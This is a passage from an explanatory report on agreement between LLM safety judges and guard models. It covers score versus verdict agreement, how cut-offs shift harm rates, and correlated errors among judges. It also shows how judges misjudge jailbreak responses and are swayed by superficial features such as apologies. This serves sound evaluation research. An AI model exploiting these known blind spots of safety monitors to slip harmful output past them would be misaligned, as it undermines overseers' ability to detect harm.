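|---|---|---|
| Same score | 63.0% | 41.3% |
| Same score, corrected for chance | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Within one point | 97.8% | 82.6% |
| Within one point, corrected for chance | 0.95 | 0.64 |

The corrected values assume that both judges use all five scores equally often, in which case they would give the same score by chance 20% of the time and scores within one point of each other 52% of the time.

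Real judges don't use every score equally often. On requests for harmful help, Bugaud's compliance rates imply that Gemma gave a harm score of 1 to about 47% of responses, 2 to 12%, 3 to 27%, and 4 or 5 to the remaining 14%. If both judges used the scores this way, by chance they would give the same score about 32% of the time and come within one point 50% to 58% of the time. Exact agreement corrected for chance would fall from 0.54 to about 0.46, while the within-one figure would stay near 0.95. This is only a rough check, because Llama may have used the scale differently.

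The judges agreed much more on verdicts than on exact scores. With the cut-off at 3, their verdicts matched on 94.9% of responses (kappa 0.90).

### Why the verdicts matched when the scores didn't

All the published percentages fit a total of 138 responses, so two of the 140 probably had no usable score. Assuming 138, the harm scores differed on 51 responses, by one point on 48 and by more on 3. The verdicts differed on only 7, so most of the score differences must have been between scores on the same side of the cut-off, such as 1 and 2 or 3 and 4.

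At least one other cut-off would have given lower agreement. A one-point difference changes the verdict at exactly one cut-off (scores of 3 and 4, for example, give different verdicts only with a cut-off of 4), and a larger difference changes it at two or more. The 51 differences, 48 of one point and 3 larger, therefore produce at least 48 + 3 × 2 = 54 verdict disagreements across the four possible cut-offs. Seven of these occur at 3, which leaves at least 47 for cut-offs of 2, 4 and 5. At least one of those three cut-offs must therefore have 16 or more disagreements, so the judges' verdicts there match on at most 88.4% of responses.

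The kappa of 0.90 also depends on the share of responses in the sample that the judges counted as compliance. A kappa of 0.90 with 94.9% agreement implies that this share was about half. Gemma's compliance rate on trafficking was only 14.7%. If both judges had counted 14.7% of responses as compliance and still agreed on 94.9% of them, their kappa would have been 0.80.

High agreement on scores doesn't guarantee high agreement on verdicts either. In *Chain of Risk*, LLM judges gave exactly the same 1-to-5 score as human annotators 84.7% of the time for models' reasoning and 86.7% for their final responses, both well above the 63.0% for Bugaud's two judges. But when the scores were converted to verdicts with a cut-off of 4, the kappas between judges and humans were only 0.71 and 0.74.

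Bugaud's refusal scores are less well supported than the harm scores. The two judges differed by at least two points on 24 of the 138 responses. They still ordered the responses similarly (the rank correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.87 for harm), so one judge may simply have given higher refusal scores than the other. Bugaud also reports how often models refused strongly (a refusal score of 4 or 5), but doesn't report the judges' agreement on that label. The kappa of 0.90 applies only to compliance.

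Near misses are common in other studies of severity scores too. *SafeAtlas-VL* describes a guard model that rates content on five levels from safe to unsafe. The model's rating matched the level people chose on 59.8% of 600 examples and was within one level on 91.7%.

Some judges disagree by a wide margin. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compared clinicians' and GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot conversations about suicide. In the most common disagreement, clinicians rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice while GPT-4o rated it as having high potential for harm. These ratings would not count as a match even under relaxed agreement.

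Partial credit for near matches can also make little difference. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels with human ones, and partial credit raised average kappa only from 0.64 to 0.67, although kappa for misinformation rose from 0.59 to 0.71. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had eight LLMs assign AI incidents to the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Even with quadratic weights, four of the eight agreed with the human consensus less than chance would predict. The pilot covered only 10 incidents, so one or two changed ratings could alter the result.

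### How much the cut-off changes a rate

Bugaud recalculated the compliance rates at three cut-offs, using Gemma's scores:

| Area | Cut-off of 2 | Cut-off of 3 | Cut-off of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 88.0% | 85.7% | 56.7% |
| Science fraud | 75.7% | 69.7% | 21.7% |
| Labour abuses | 66.7% | 49.7% | 5.7% |
| Elections | 40.3% | 25.0% | 9.3% |
| Environmental crime | 34.0% | 24.7% | 0.7% |
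| Corruption | 45.3% | 21.7% | 3.3% |
| Trafficking | 23.7% | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Two judges can agree within one point on every response and still produce very different compliance rates. If a second judge always scored one point higher than Gemma, except where Gemma already gives a 5, the two would have perfect within-one agreement. But with a cut-off of 3, the compliance rate on the corruption requests would be 45.3% with the second judge and 21.7% with Gemma, because every response that Gemma scored 2 would now count. With a judge one point more lenient than Gemma, the rate would be 3.3%.

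The order of the areas changes much less. Kendall's tau compares two rankings pair by pair and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. It is 0.81 between the rankings at cut-offs of 2 and 3, and 0.71 between those at 3 and 4. Two of the 21 pairs of areas change order in the first comparison, and three do in the second. Surveillance and science fraud have the highest rates at every cut-off.

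One of the reversals is large, though. With a cut-off of 3, models complied with requests involving labour abuses twice as often as with those involving election manipulation, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. With a cut-off of 4, they complied more often with election manipulation. Bugaud divides the areas into low, medium and high compliance and argues that the separation survives at 4. The low and high groups do remain separate, but labour abuses, the only area in the medium group, falls below election manipulation.

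Researchers disagree on where the cut-off belongs. On scales from 1 to 5, *MHSafeEval* (2026), which scores chatbots acting as counsellors, counts a 2 as harmful, while Bugaud requires a 3 and *Chain of Risk* a 4. The rubrics differ, so a 3 in one study may not mean the same as a 3 in another, but applying the three cut-offs to the same corruption scores would give rates of 45.3%, 21.7% and 3.3%.

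Two judges that agree exactly on the original labels can still end up with different verdicts if researchers convert those labels differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. In strict mode, controversial counts as unsafe, and in loose mode it counts as safe. On the Aegis prompts, the largest version's F1 was 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode did better, with 81.3% against 68.8%. On seven sets of English responses, the two modes' scores differed by at most 6.3 points, so the choice of mode mattered less for judging responses than for judging prompts.

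### A limit on how far two rates can differ

Agreement on verdicts limits the difference between two judges' harm rates. Suppose that both judges flag a share *a* of the outputs, only judge A flags a further share *b*, and only judge B flags a share *c*:

- Judge A's harm rate is *a* + *b*, and judge B's is *a* + *c*.
- The difference between the rates is *b* − *c*.
- The share of verdict disagreements is *b* + *c*.

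Neither *b* nor *c* can be negative, so *b* − *c* lies between −(*b* + *c*) and *b* + *c*. The rates therefore differ by at most the share of verdict disagreements, and they reach that limit only when every disagreement goes the same way.

Bugaud's judges disagreed on 7 of 138 verdicts, so their compliance rates on that sample differ by at most 5.1 points. On elections, they agreed on only 85% of verdicts, so the rates could differ by up to 15 points. They agreed on every verdict for corruption and surveillance, but the sample had only about 20 responses per area, which is weak evidence about responses outside it. If two judges disagreed on 10% of all corruption responses, a random sample of 20 would contain no disagreements 12% of the time.

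High within-one agreement does not limit how far two judges' harm rates can differ. If judge A scores every response 2 and judge B scores every response 3, their within-one agreement is 100%. But if scores of 3 or more count as harmful, the harm rate is 0% under judge A and 100% under judge B.

A researcher who also has judge A's full set of scores can put limits on judge B's rate. If the judges never differ by more than one point, judge B's rate at a cut-off of 3 must lie between judge A's rates at cut-offs of 4 and 2. For corruption, that range is 3.3% to 45.3%, which is too wide to be very useful.

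If two judges flag very different shares of the same conversations, they must disagree on many of them. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 LLM judges on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. Of 465 harmless conversations, Mistral-medium-3 flagged 90% as harmful and a small Qwen3 model flagged 3%, so the two must have given different verdicts on at least 87%. Judges would probably disagree less on ordinary conversations, because most of this dataset consists of conversations on which a screening panel of six models had split four to two.

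Similar flagging rates are much weaker evidence of agreement. GPT-4o flagged 25% of the harmless conversations and GPT-5.4 flagged 26%, so they may have disagreed on anywhere from 1% to 51% of those conversations.

### What is known about agreement on harm categories

Top-k agreement applies directly to harm categories if each judge ranks them, but most judges name only one. No published study appears to report top-k agreement on harm categories between two LLM judges or two guard models, and even reports of exact agreement are hard to find.

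*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) has the largest relevant dataset. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. Three LLMs (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) each sorted 6,639 reported incidents into 20 kinds of risk, or marked them "out of scope". The paper groups the incidents by whether all three models, two or none chose the same label. Its headline kappa of 0.20 compares an expert ranking of risks with a ranking based on the incidents, so it doesn't measure agreement between the models.

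Precision, the share of incidents with a given label that belonged in that category, varied greatly between categories. Lambros and Wilson estimated it at 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions, but only 13% for weaknesses in vector stores, the databases that many AI systems search for relevant documents. The classifier often confused vector store weaknesses with data poisoning. It also had trouble telling attacks that expose a model's hidden instructions from attacks that override them, since an attacker may do one in order to do the other.

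Some incidents fit several categories equally well. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation is misinformation, abuse of AI as a weapon, and an attack that uses images to get past a safety filter. Three models could each choose a different one of these labels, and exact agreement would count this as complete disagreement. If each model had ranked its top three, they might all have listed the same labels. Each LLM named only one label, so it is impossible to tell from the data how often this happened.

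*SafeAtlas-VL* reports that its guard model chose the correct harm category out of 15 for 76.7% of examples, and that GPT-5.4 did so for 73.3% under the same protocol. If both figures cover the same examples, both models were right on at least 50% of them and exactly one was right on at least 3.4%, so their exact agreement was between 50% and 96.6%.

The guard model's errors were also widely scattered, with its two most common confusions accounting for only 51 of 910 errors (about 6%). Top-k accuracy could show how many of the errors had the correct category among the model's next choices. Unlike merging categories, it doesn't require a researcher to decide beforehand which categories are similar.

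The closest direct comparison of two LLM judges covers reasoning failures rather than harms. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two LLMs sorted 600 outputs from compressed models by type of failure and agreed on 71.3%. Agreement was 90.3% for outputs with no failure, 38.8% for one kind of failure, 7.7% for needless extra work after reaching the right answer, and 0% for a small early error that grows through the later steps. Two people using the same categories reached a kappa of 0.91, so the categories were usable, but the LLM judges couldn't apply some of them consistently.

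*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a relaxed measure of agreement for an LLM that sorted scoring criteria into seven dimensions of harm. The LLM matched at least one of two human annotators on 81.9% of the criteria, but its kappa with the human consensus was 0.59. Accepting either annotator's label makes a match easier when the annotators differ, because a random choice among seven labels would then match 29% of the time instead of 14%.

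MIT's incident tracker required its LLMs to choose a single category, but the MIT team suggests scoring the relevance of all seven main categories in future. Those scores would give a full ranking, so top-k agreement could be measured directly.

### Confusing two harms, or harm with no harm

If one judge labels a message fraud and the other labels it property violation, they still agree that it is harmful and that someone should review it. If one of them instead chooses "no harm", they also disagree about whether the message is harmful. A single figure for category agreement combines these two kinds of disagreement.

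Annotators can disagree more often about whether a prompt is harmful than about its harm category. Two people checked the labels of 500 Arabic prompts for *SalamahBench*, and their final labels differed on 45. They disagreed about whether the prompt was harmful in 28 of these cases and about the category in the other 17. They only had to accept or reject a proposed category, so they might have disagreed about categories more often if they had chosen freely.

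Lambros and Wilson's data support the same conclusion. A reviewer checked 1,200 incidents by hand and found that about 38% belonged to none of the 20 kinds of risk. The paper's baseline classifier never labelled an incident "out of scope", while one of the newer models correctly gave that label to 49% of the out-of-scope incidents. The two classifiers must therefore have disagreed about whether an incident fit any of the 20 kinds in about 19% of the checked cases.

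Ren and colleagues found that judges confuse harm with no harm in both directions. For 16 of the 20 judges, precision on the "no harm" label was below 80%, which means that more than a fifth of the conversations they called harmless were harmful. Ren and colleagues therefore describe the label as difficult, but they attribute the low precision to judges flagging too much, when it shows the opposite error. The evidence that some judges flag too much is their false alarms on harmless conversations. Mistral-medium-3 had the most false alarms but perfect precision on "no harm", because it called only 48 conversations harmless and was right about all of them.

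Treating "no harm" as one more category makes top-k agreement misleading. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a role-play, group members attack one another after losing their "sacrifice". The correct label is "no harm", but some judges chose physical aggression. If one judge ranks "no harm" first and physical aggression second, and another reverses the order, they agree at k = 2 despite giving opposite verdicts. It is better to measure agreement on the verdict first, and then top-k agreement on the type of harm among the outputs that both judges flagged.

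Some harm categories are easily confused both with harmless content and with other harm categories. The classifiers in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* mistook harmful advice for harmless advice and for the act it recommended. Much larger models of different designs made the same mistakes, so the paper attributes them to the category. It proposes limiting the category to bad specialist advice and classifying advice on how to commit an act under the act itself.

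A different solution is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each category. Berlin and Swanda (2026) did this for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Three LLMs and three people read the same long rule document for each category and labelled 392 conversations. On whether a user intended a non-violent crime, the people disagreed with each other in 30.1% of conversations and the LLMs in 8.4%. The people often treated the categories as mutually exclusive, so they did not count a conversation as non-violent crime if they had filed it under financial harm. With separate questions, both judges of the bank message in the first section could answer "yes" to both fraud and property violation, and would not have to choose which comes first.

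Clearer rules also reduced disagreement. On ordinary ChatGPT conversations, pairs of LLMs gave different labels to between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000 when each category had a one-paragraph definition. With the full rule documents, the strongest models differed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. But harm is rare in such conversations, and 3 disagreements per 1,000 would still be a lot if only 5 per 1,000 were harmful.

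### Which agreement each use requires

| Use | What the judges must agree on | Are near matches enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | The order of the models' harm rates | Often, if one judge is stricter by a similar amount for every model |
| Reporting a harm rate | The share of outputs at or above the cut-off | Only if the two scores rarely fall on opposite sides of the cut-off |
| Counting types of harm | The number of outputs in each category | Only if confusions cancel out or the researcher merges the confused categories |
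| Blocking one output | The verdict on that output | Only if both scores, or both categories, lead to the same action |

The limit on rates also shows when switching judges can't change the ranking of two models. Suppose judge A gives model X a higher harm rate than model Y. Switching to judge B can lower X's rate by at most the share of X's responses on which the judges disagree, and raise Y's rate by at most the corresponding share of Y's responses. The order can't change if the original gap is larger than those two shares combined.

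If two judges disagreed on 5.1% of each model's responses, switching judges could not reverse the order of any two of Bugaud's open-weight models whose compliance rates differ by more than 10.2 points. Mistral Nemo's average rate of 57.4% would stay above Gemma's 44.3%, but DeepSeek R1's 50.5% might not. Bugaud also tested three Claude models, whose rates were 0.2%, 0.7% and 1.2%. Disagreement on 1% of responses could change their order.

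This is a worst case. Disagreements usually partly cancel out, and a judge that is stricter overall may raise every model's rate by a similar amount. A researcher who has both judges' scores for every model can compare the two rankings directly.

When a study reports a rate, disagreements between the judges may again cancel out. The relevant measure is agreement at the study's cut-off. Exact agreement on scores is stricter than necessary because a 4 and a 5 usually give the same verdict, and within-one agreement is too lenient for the reason given above.

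If two judges choose the same category for 90% of outputs, their shares for any category, such as fraud, can't differ by more than 10 percentage points. High top-k agreement doesn't limit the difference in this way. Judge A could label every output as fraud while judge B labels every output as property violation, with each ranking the other's choice second. Their top-2 agreement would be 100%, but the share of outputs labeled as fraud would be 100% for judge A and 0% for judge B.

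Judges with similar overall harm rates can still disagree about the type of harm. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that three guard models flagged similar shares of responses but for different harms. Lambros and Wilson warn that when categories overlap, the count rises for whichever one the classifier tends to assign. For the deepfake incidents, one combined count for the three overlapping categories would be more reliable than three separate ones.

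When a judge decides whether to block a single response, disagreements can't cancel out as they can in an overall rate. Bugaud's judges would treat about one response in 20 differently, even if their overall rates were identical. Confusing fraud with property violation matters if the system blocks only one of them or sends them to different teams, but not if it simply blocks both. Top-2 agreement may be good enough if a human reviewer will see both labels.

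When judges disagree about the verdict itself, neither verdict is an obvious choice. *SafeAtlas-VL* combined the verdicts of three guard models into five levels and checked the levels against existing labels. At the middle level, where the guards' verdicts conflicted without leaning clearly either way, 48.5% of the responses were labeled unsafe. Blocking all of them would be wrong about half the time, so they are good candidates for human review.

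## When two judges agree and are both wrong

A team with two judges can reduce human review by sending reviewers only the conflicting verdicts, much as Pan and colleagues did with 3–2 votes among their five judges. This is safe only if the judges are usually right when they agree, which the team can't tell from the agreement itself.

### How far agreement limits accuracy

Suppose two judges give yes-or-no verdicts and agree on a share *A* of the outputs. If every output has one right verdict, exactly one judge is right wherever they disagree. Their mean accuracy is therefore highest if they are right every time they agree, and lowest if they are wrong every time:

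- Highest: *A* + (1 − *A*)/2 = (1 + *A*)/2
- Lowest: (1 − *A*)/2

If two judges choose between two labels and agree 90% of the time, their mean accuracy can be from 5% to 95%. Low agreement is more informative because it lowers the maximum. Claude Haiku matched the other five judges on only 44.9% of verdicts about the safety of regulated advice, so the mean of Haiku's accuracy and the others' average accuracy was at most 72%. With more than two labels, the maximum stays the same, but both judges can be wrong where they disagree, so the minimum falls to zero.

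*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this kind of reasoning by working out every set of accuracies logically consistent with the judges' responses. The judges' errors are independent in some of these sets and correlated in others, and we can't tell from the responses alone which set is true.

An accuracy of 5% is implausible for any serious judge, but ruling out accuracies below 50% still leaves a wide range. Narrowing it further requires an assumption about how the judges' errors overlap. If two judges each have an error rate *q*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they disagree on a share 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 − *ρ*) of the outputs. Suppose both do better than chance and agree on 90% of outputs. If their errors are independent (*ρ* = 0), each is right on 95% of outputs and both are wrong on 0.3%. If the correlation is 0.56, each is right on 87% and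 both are wrong on 8%.

### Correcting for shared accuracy

Accurate judges agree often because both are right, so high agreement doesn't mean they make the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure called CAPA that corrects for agreement that comes from accuracy. CAPA builds on error consistency, an earlier measure from research on image classifiers.

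Suppose two judges label 1,000 outputs, half of them harmful. Each judge flags half of the outputs and is right on 900, and the two judges agree on 900. They must therefore both be right on 850 and both be wrong on 50. Independent judges with the same accuracies would both be wrong on only 10, on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for 50% agreement by chance and comes to 0.80. Error consistency corrects for the agreement of two independent judges with the same accuracies, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, and comes to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

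With yes-or-no verdicts, CAPA gives the same 0.44. It differs from error consistency when there are more labels or when the models' probabilities are available:

1. For each item, multiply the two models' probabilities for each label and add up the products. The average over all items is the observed agreement.
2. Calculate the average probability that each model gives to the right label, *p*₁ and *p*₂.
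3. With *m* labels, expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*m* − 1). This assumes independent models that spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong labels.
4. Apply the kappa formula.

Using probabilities softens the effect of near ties. If one model gives two labels 0.51 and 0.49 and another gives them 0.49 and 0.51, their first choices differ, but step 1 gives an agreement of 0.50. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 against 0.51 and 0.49 give almost the same figure, 0.51, although both models choose the same label. CAPA therefore gives credit for near ties, as top-k agreement does, without requiring a choice of k. But an uncertain model doesn't fully agree with itself, since 0.51 and 0.49 against the same probabilities also give 0.50. Step 2 also requires the right labels, so the judges' outputs alone aren't enough to calculate CAPA.

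Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Among models of similar accuracy from different developers, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine LLM judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the solutions. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, and this remained true after controlling for the accuracy of the marked models. Neither test involved safety judgments.

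*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, as do models from the same developer. Its main measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. That measure would work for harm categories but not for yes-or-no verdicts, because two wrong verdicts are always the same.

### Shared errors among judges

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides newer evidence from LLM judges. Five small open-weight models, each used with two different prompts, served as ten judges that picked the better of two answers. On 1,133 pairs of answers with known labels, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the equivalent number of independent judges is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*), so these ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5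 independent ones.

Three frontier judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, two judges with that correlation would disagree on about 6% of pairs and be wrong together on about 5%. A reviewer who read only the disagreements would miss roughly two in five of the pairs that at least one judge got wrong.

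Wrong labels could explain part of this, since two good judges will both seem wrong when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, and the correlation among the ten small-model judges barely changed. But a few wrong labels matter more for judges who make few errors. If 4% of the labels were wrong, two judges who were truly right 96% of the time and erred independently would appear to be right 92% of the time, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46.

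Choosing judges from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open-weight one, though the small judges were right on only about two thirds of the pairs.

Replacing an LLM judge with a classifier may not make the errors independent either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two models that take a written criterion and return a probability for each permitted answer. LLM judges gave the same wrong answer on 96.0% of the most confident errors made by one model, Jev, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. The criteria concerned the quality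 of essays, chatbot replies and other texts, not their safety.

### Agreement with each other but not with experts

*Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* has the widest gap between LLM judges' agreement with each other and their agreement with experts. The LLMs were given 450 pairs of replies, each pair responding to the same hateful message, and chose the more coherent reply or called a tie. OLMo 2 32B's kappa for these choices was 0.764 with Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.214 with the experts. Averaged over all criteria, prompts and partner models, OLMo's kappa was 0.390 with other LLMs and 0.107 with the experts. On whether a reply was fit to use without editing, its kappa was 0.746 with one LLM and about zero with the experts.

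The reference labels may account for some of the gap. The experts scored each reply separately rather than comparing two replies, and the researchers counted equal scores as a tie, which made 224 of the 450 coherence labels ties. An expert who gave two replies the same score might still have preferred one of them. When the researchers derived another model's choices from separate scores in the same way, its kappa with the experts rose from 0.245 to 0.353, which is still less than half the kappa of 0.764 between OLMo and Llama.

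### Safety judges on unfamiliar outputs

Developers usually validate a safety judge on a fixed set of outputs, and researchers then use it on other models and on prompts designed to get past those models' safeguards. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) tested four safety judges under those conditions, using 6,642 human-verified labels for responses from four models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often right only about half the time. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on answers to unmodified harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. Changing the cut-off didn't fix this. For one model's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

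People labelled only responses that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. This left out most of the easy refusals, so these figures don't describe the judges' accuracy on all responses.

The same selection lets us estimate how much StrongREJECT inflates success rates. People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that each step up the five-point harm scale had fewer responses, so the top three levels, which count as harmful, can't hold more than 60% of them.) Schwinn and colleagues correct a success rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that were right. At 22%, a reported rate of 50% would fall to 11%. The true share varies by attack and model, and in one comparison the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest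 corrected rate. The correction can only lower a rate, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

False alarms also add up when researchers count an attempt as successful if a judge flags any of many responses. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would flag at least one response in a set of 100 harmless ones 63% of the time.

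The judges also tended to make the same errors. Three of the four were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that the other three judges had all misjudged. If their errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy would have been about the same in both cases. On several of the study's 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently contradicted the human labels.

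### Wording that sways many judges the same way

Judges can share errors because they react to the same superficial features. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, on pairs of responses that were identical except that one began with an apology. The right answer was that the two were equally safe, but nine of the 11 favoured the apologetic one. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it reached 98%. Most pairs of these judges would therefore often have agreed on the wrong answer.

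The effect was smaller in realistic comparisons between two models' responses. Adding apologies to one model's responses raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Padding the responses without changing their meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. When judges compared a response with its own padded copy, several preferred the shorter version, contrary to the common belief that LLM judges favor long answers.

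A judge's agreement with people didn't predict how much the apology affected it. GPT-4 Turbo matched human preferences 67% of the time and Command R Plus 62%, but the apology hardly affected Command R Plus. If safe responses in a validation set usually contain apologies, a judge can score well by recognising apologies.

### When a majority vote helps

Majority votes work well when judges are about equally good and their errors are independent. Three such judges with 80% accuracy reach about 90% by majority vote. But if their accuracies are 90%, 75% and 70%, the majority reaches only 88.5%, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the best one. Shared errors reduce the benefit further.

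A majority vote can even be less accurate than the average judge in it. With three judges, this happens when exactly one is right more often than exactly two are. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges had a mean accuracy of 71%, but their majority was right on 68%. The majority of a mixed panel of six frontier and five small judges was right on 71.3%, although the panel's mean accuracy was only 67%. On general answers, the three frontier judges did better than the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%.

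Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose a panel of three judges partly because the judges' biases pointed in opposite directions. The panel's majority vote was much less sensitive to superficial features than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it. It agreed with people 70% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single judge.

Some LLM judges do agree well with people. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, Reese and colleagues compared three LLMs with a human consensus on 448 yes-or-no questions about replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. The LLMs' majority vote reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone. Unlike in the counterspeech study, each LLM agreed with the human consensus about as well as with the other LLMs.

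The questions probably helped, because they were narrow, such as whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, and clinicians had helped write them. Before the main test, the researchers also reworded questions on which human raters disagreed. The test was small, though, with 64 replies to 16 messages, and the raters had no clinical training.

### When people disagree

The limit on mean accuracy assumes that every output has one right verdict. When people disagree about the verdict, the same calculation gives a limit on how well a judge can match them. If two people give different verdicts on 20% of the outputs, any judge contradicts one of them on each of those outputs, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed 90%.

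In the psychosis study, the two human raters had a kappa of 0.80 before they discussed their differences, so Gemini's kappa of 0.75 with their consensus is close to the agreement between two people. The majority vote's kappa was highest, at 0.97, on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, and lowest, at 0.34, on whether it encouraged or embellished a delusion. The researchers suspect that the delusion question is too abstract. If so, some of the judges' apparent errors may be defensible readings of it.

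Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges with labels averaged from several people's ratings, and also checked how well each person matched the average of the others. These are the quadratic-weighted kappas for two of their datasets, with Jev and three LLMs as the judges:

| Agreement between | Essays by English learners | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| A judge and the human labels | 0.18 | 0.53 |
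| One person and the other people | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In both datasets, the judges agreed more with each other than with the labels. On the essays, people agreed with one another far more than the judges agreed with people, so the judges shared either an error or a standard that people didn't use. Jev and all three LLMs gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven datasets with rating scales, which could reflect a convention missing from the written criteria. On the chatbot replies, the judges matched the labels at least as well as individual people matched one another, so the labels may be too uncertain to show that the judges were wrong.

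People can also agree on a label because they follow a rule that the judges don't use. Schwinn and colleagues told their raters to count a response as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work. Two judges that label responses by whether they could help someone cause harm would both label such a response harmless. Both would be wrong by the raters' rule, though their label may be the right one for a study of practical danger.

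## How to measure whether two judges can replace each other

A team that wants to swap one judge for another, perhaps because the second is cheaper, can test the swap in six steps:

1. Fix the decision, the rubric, the cut-off and the largest difference that would not matter.
2. Sample responses across harm types and source models (the models that wrote the responses).
3. Run each judge several times on the same responses.
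4. Publish the full cross-table of verdicts.
5. Calculate exact, relaxed and chance-corrected agreement, with confidence intervals.
6. Have people label the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.

### Fixing the decision and choosing the sample

The first step is to decide what the judge will be used for, because a swap that doesn't affect how models rank can still distort a reported harm rate. Both judges also need the same final rubric. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety policies without changing their meaning, and some verdicts changed. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of those changes were on clear cases, where the rewording should have made no difference. These figures are upper bounds, because one rewording moved an exception to the front and may have changed the emphasis. Still, a team that edits its rubric after the test should run the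 test again.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, suggest defining a "region of practical equivalence", a range of differences too small to matter. Two judges count as equivalent only if the whole interval for their difference lies inside that region. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can easily happen with a small sample. If the margin is 2 points and the interval runs from −3 to 5, the difference isn't significant, but the judges could still differ by more than 2 points.

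The sample needs several harm types because agreement on one type is weak evidence of agreement on another, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues found with violence and regulated advice.

Source models matter for the same reason. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions and scored the judges with Youden's J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. A test that used only Qwen's answers would not have shown this difference.

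Megahed, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Decision Support with LLMs*, give a formula for the number of items needed to measure self-consistency:

n = z² × C / E²

Here z depends on the confidence level, E is the margin of error, and C depends on the agreement measure, the number of labels and the number of runs. For a margin of 0.10 with five runs and two labels, they needed 216 items for AC1, 847 for exact agreement and 1,317 for prevalence-adjusted kappa. They recommend using the largest of the three sample sizes.

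The figure for exact agreement is very conservative, since the usual formula for a percentage never requires more than about 150 independent items at the same margin and confidence level. But even 1,317 responses can be too few for a rare harm, because only about 66 of them would be harmful at a harm rate of 5%. A team can add harmful responses to the sample, as long as it weights the results to match the harm rate it expects in use.

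### Why self-consistency comes first

Suppose two judges have the same usual verdict on every response, but each departs from it on a random 10% of runs. Their verdicts match when both give the usual verdict (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%) or both depart from it (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%), so they agree 82% of the time. The 18% disagreement doesn't show that they have different standards, because each judge also disagrees with its own earlier run 18% of the time.

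Agreement between judges therefore needs comparing with each judge's self-consistency. For a given response, let *a* be the probability that judge A flags it on any one run, and *b* the same for judge B. With yes-or-no verdicts, and runs that are independent of one another:

average self-consistency of the two judges − agreement between them = average of (*a* − *b*)²

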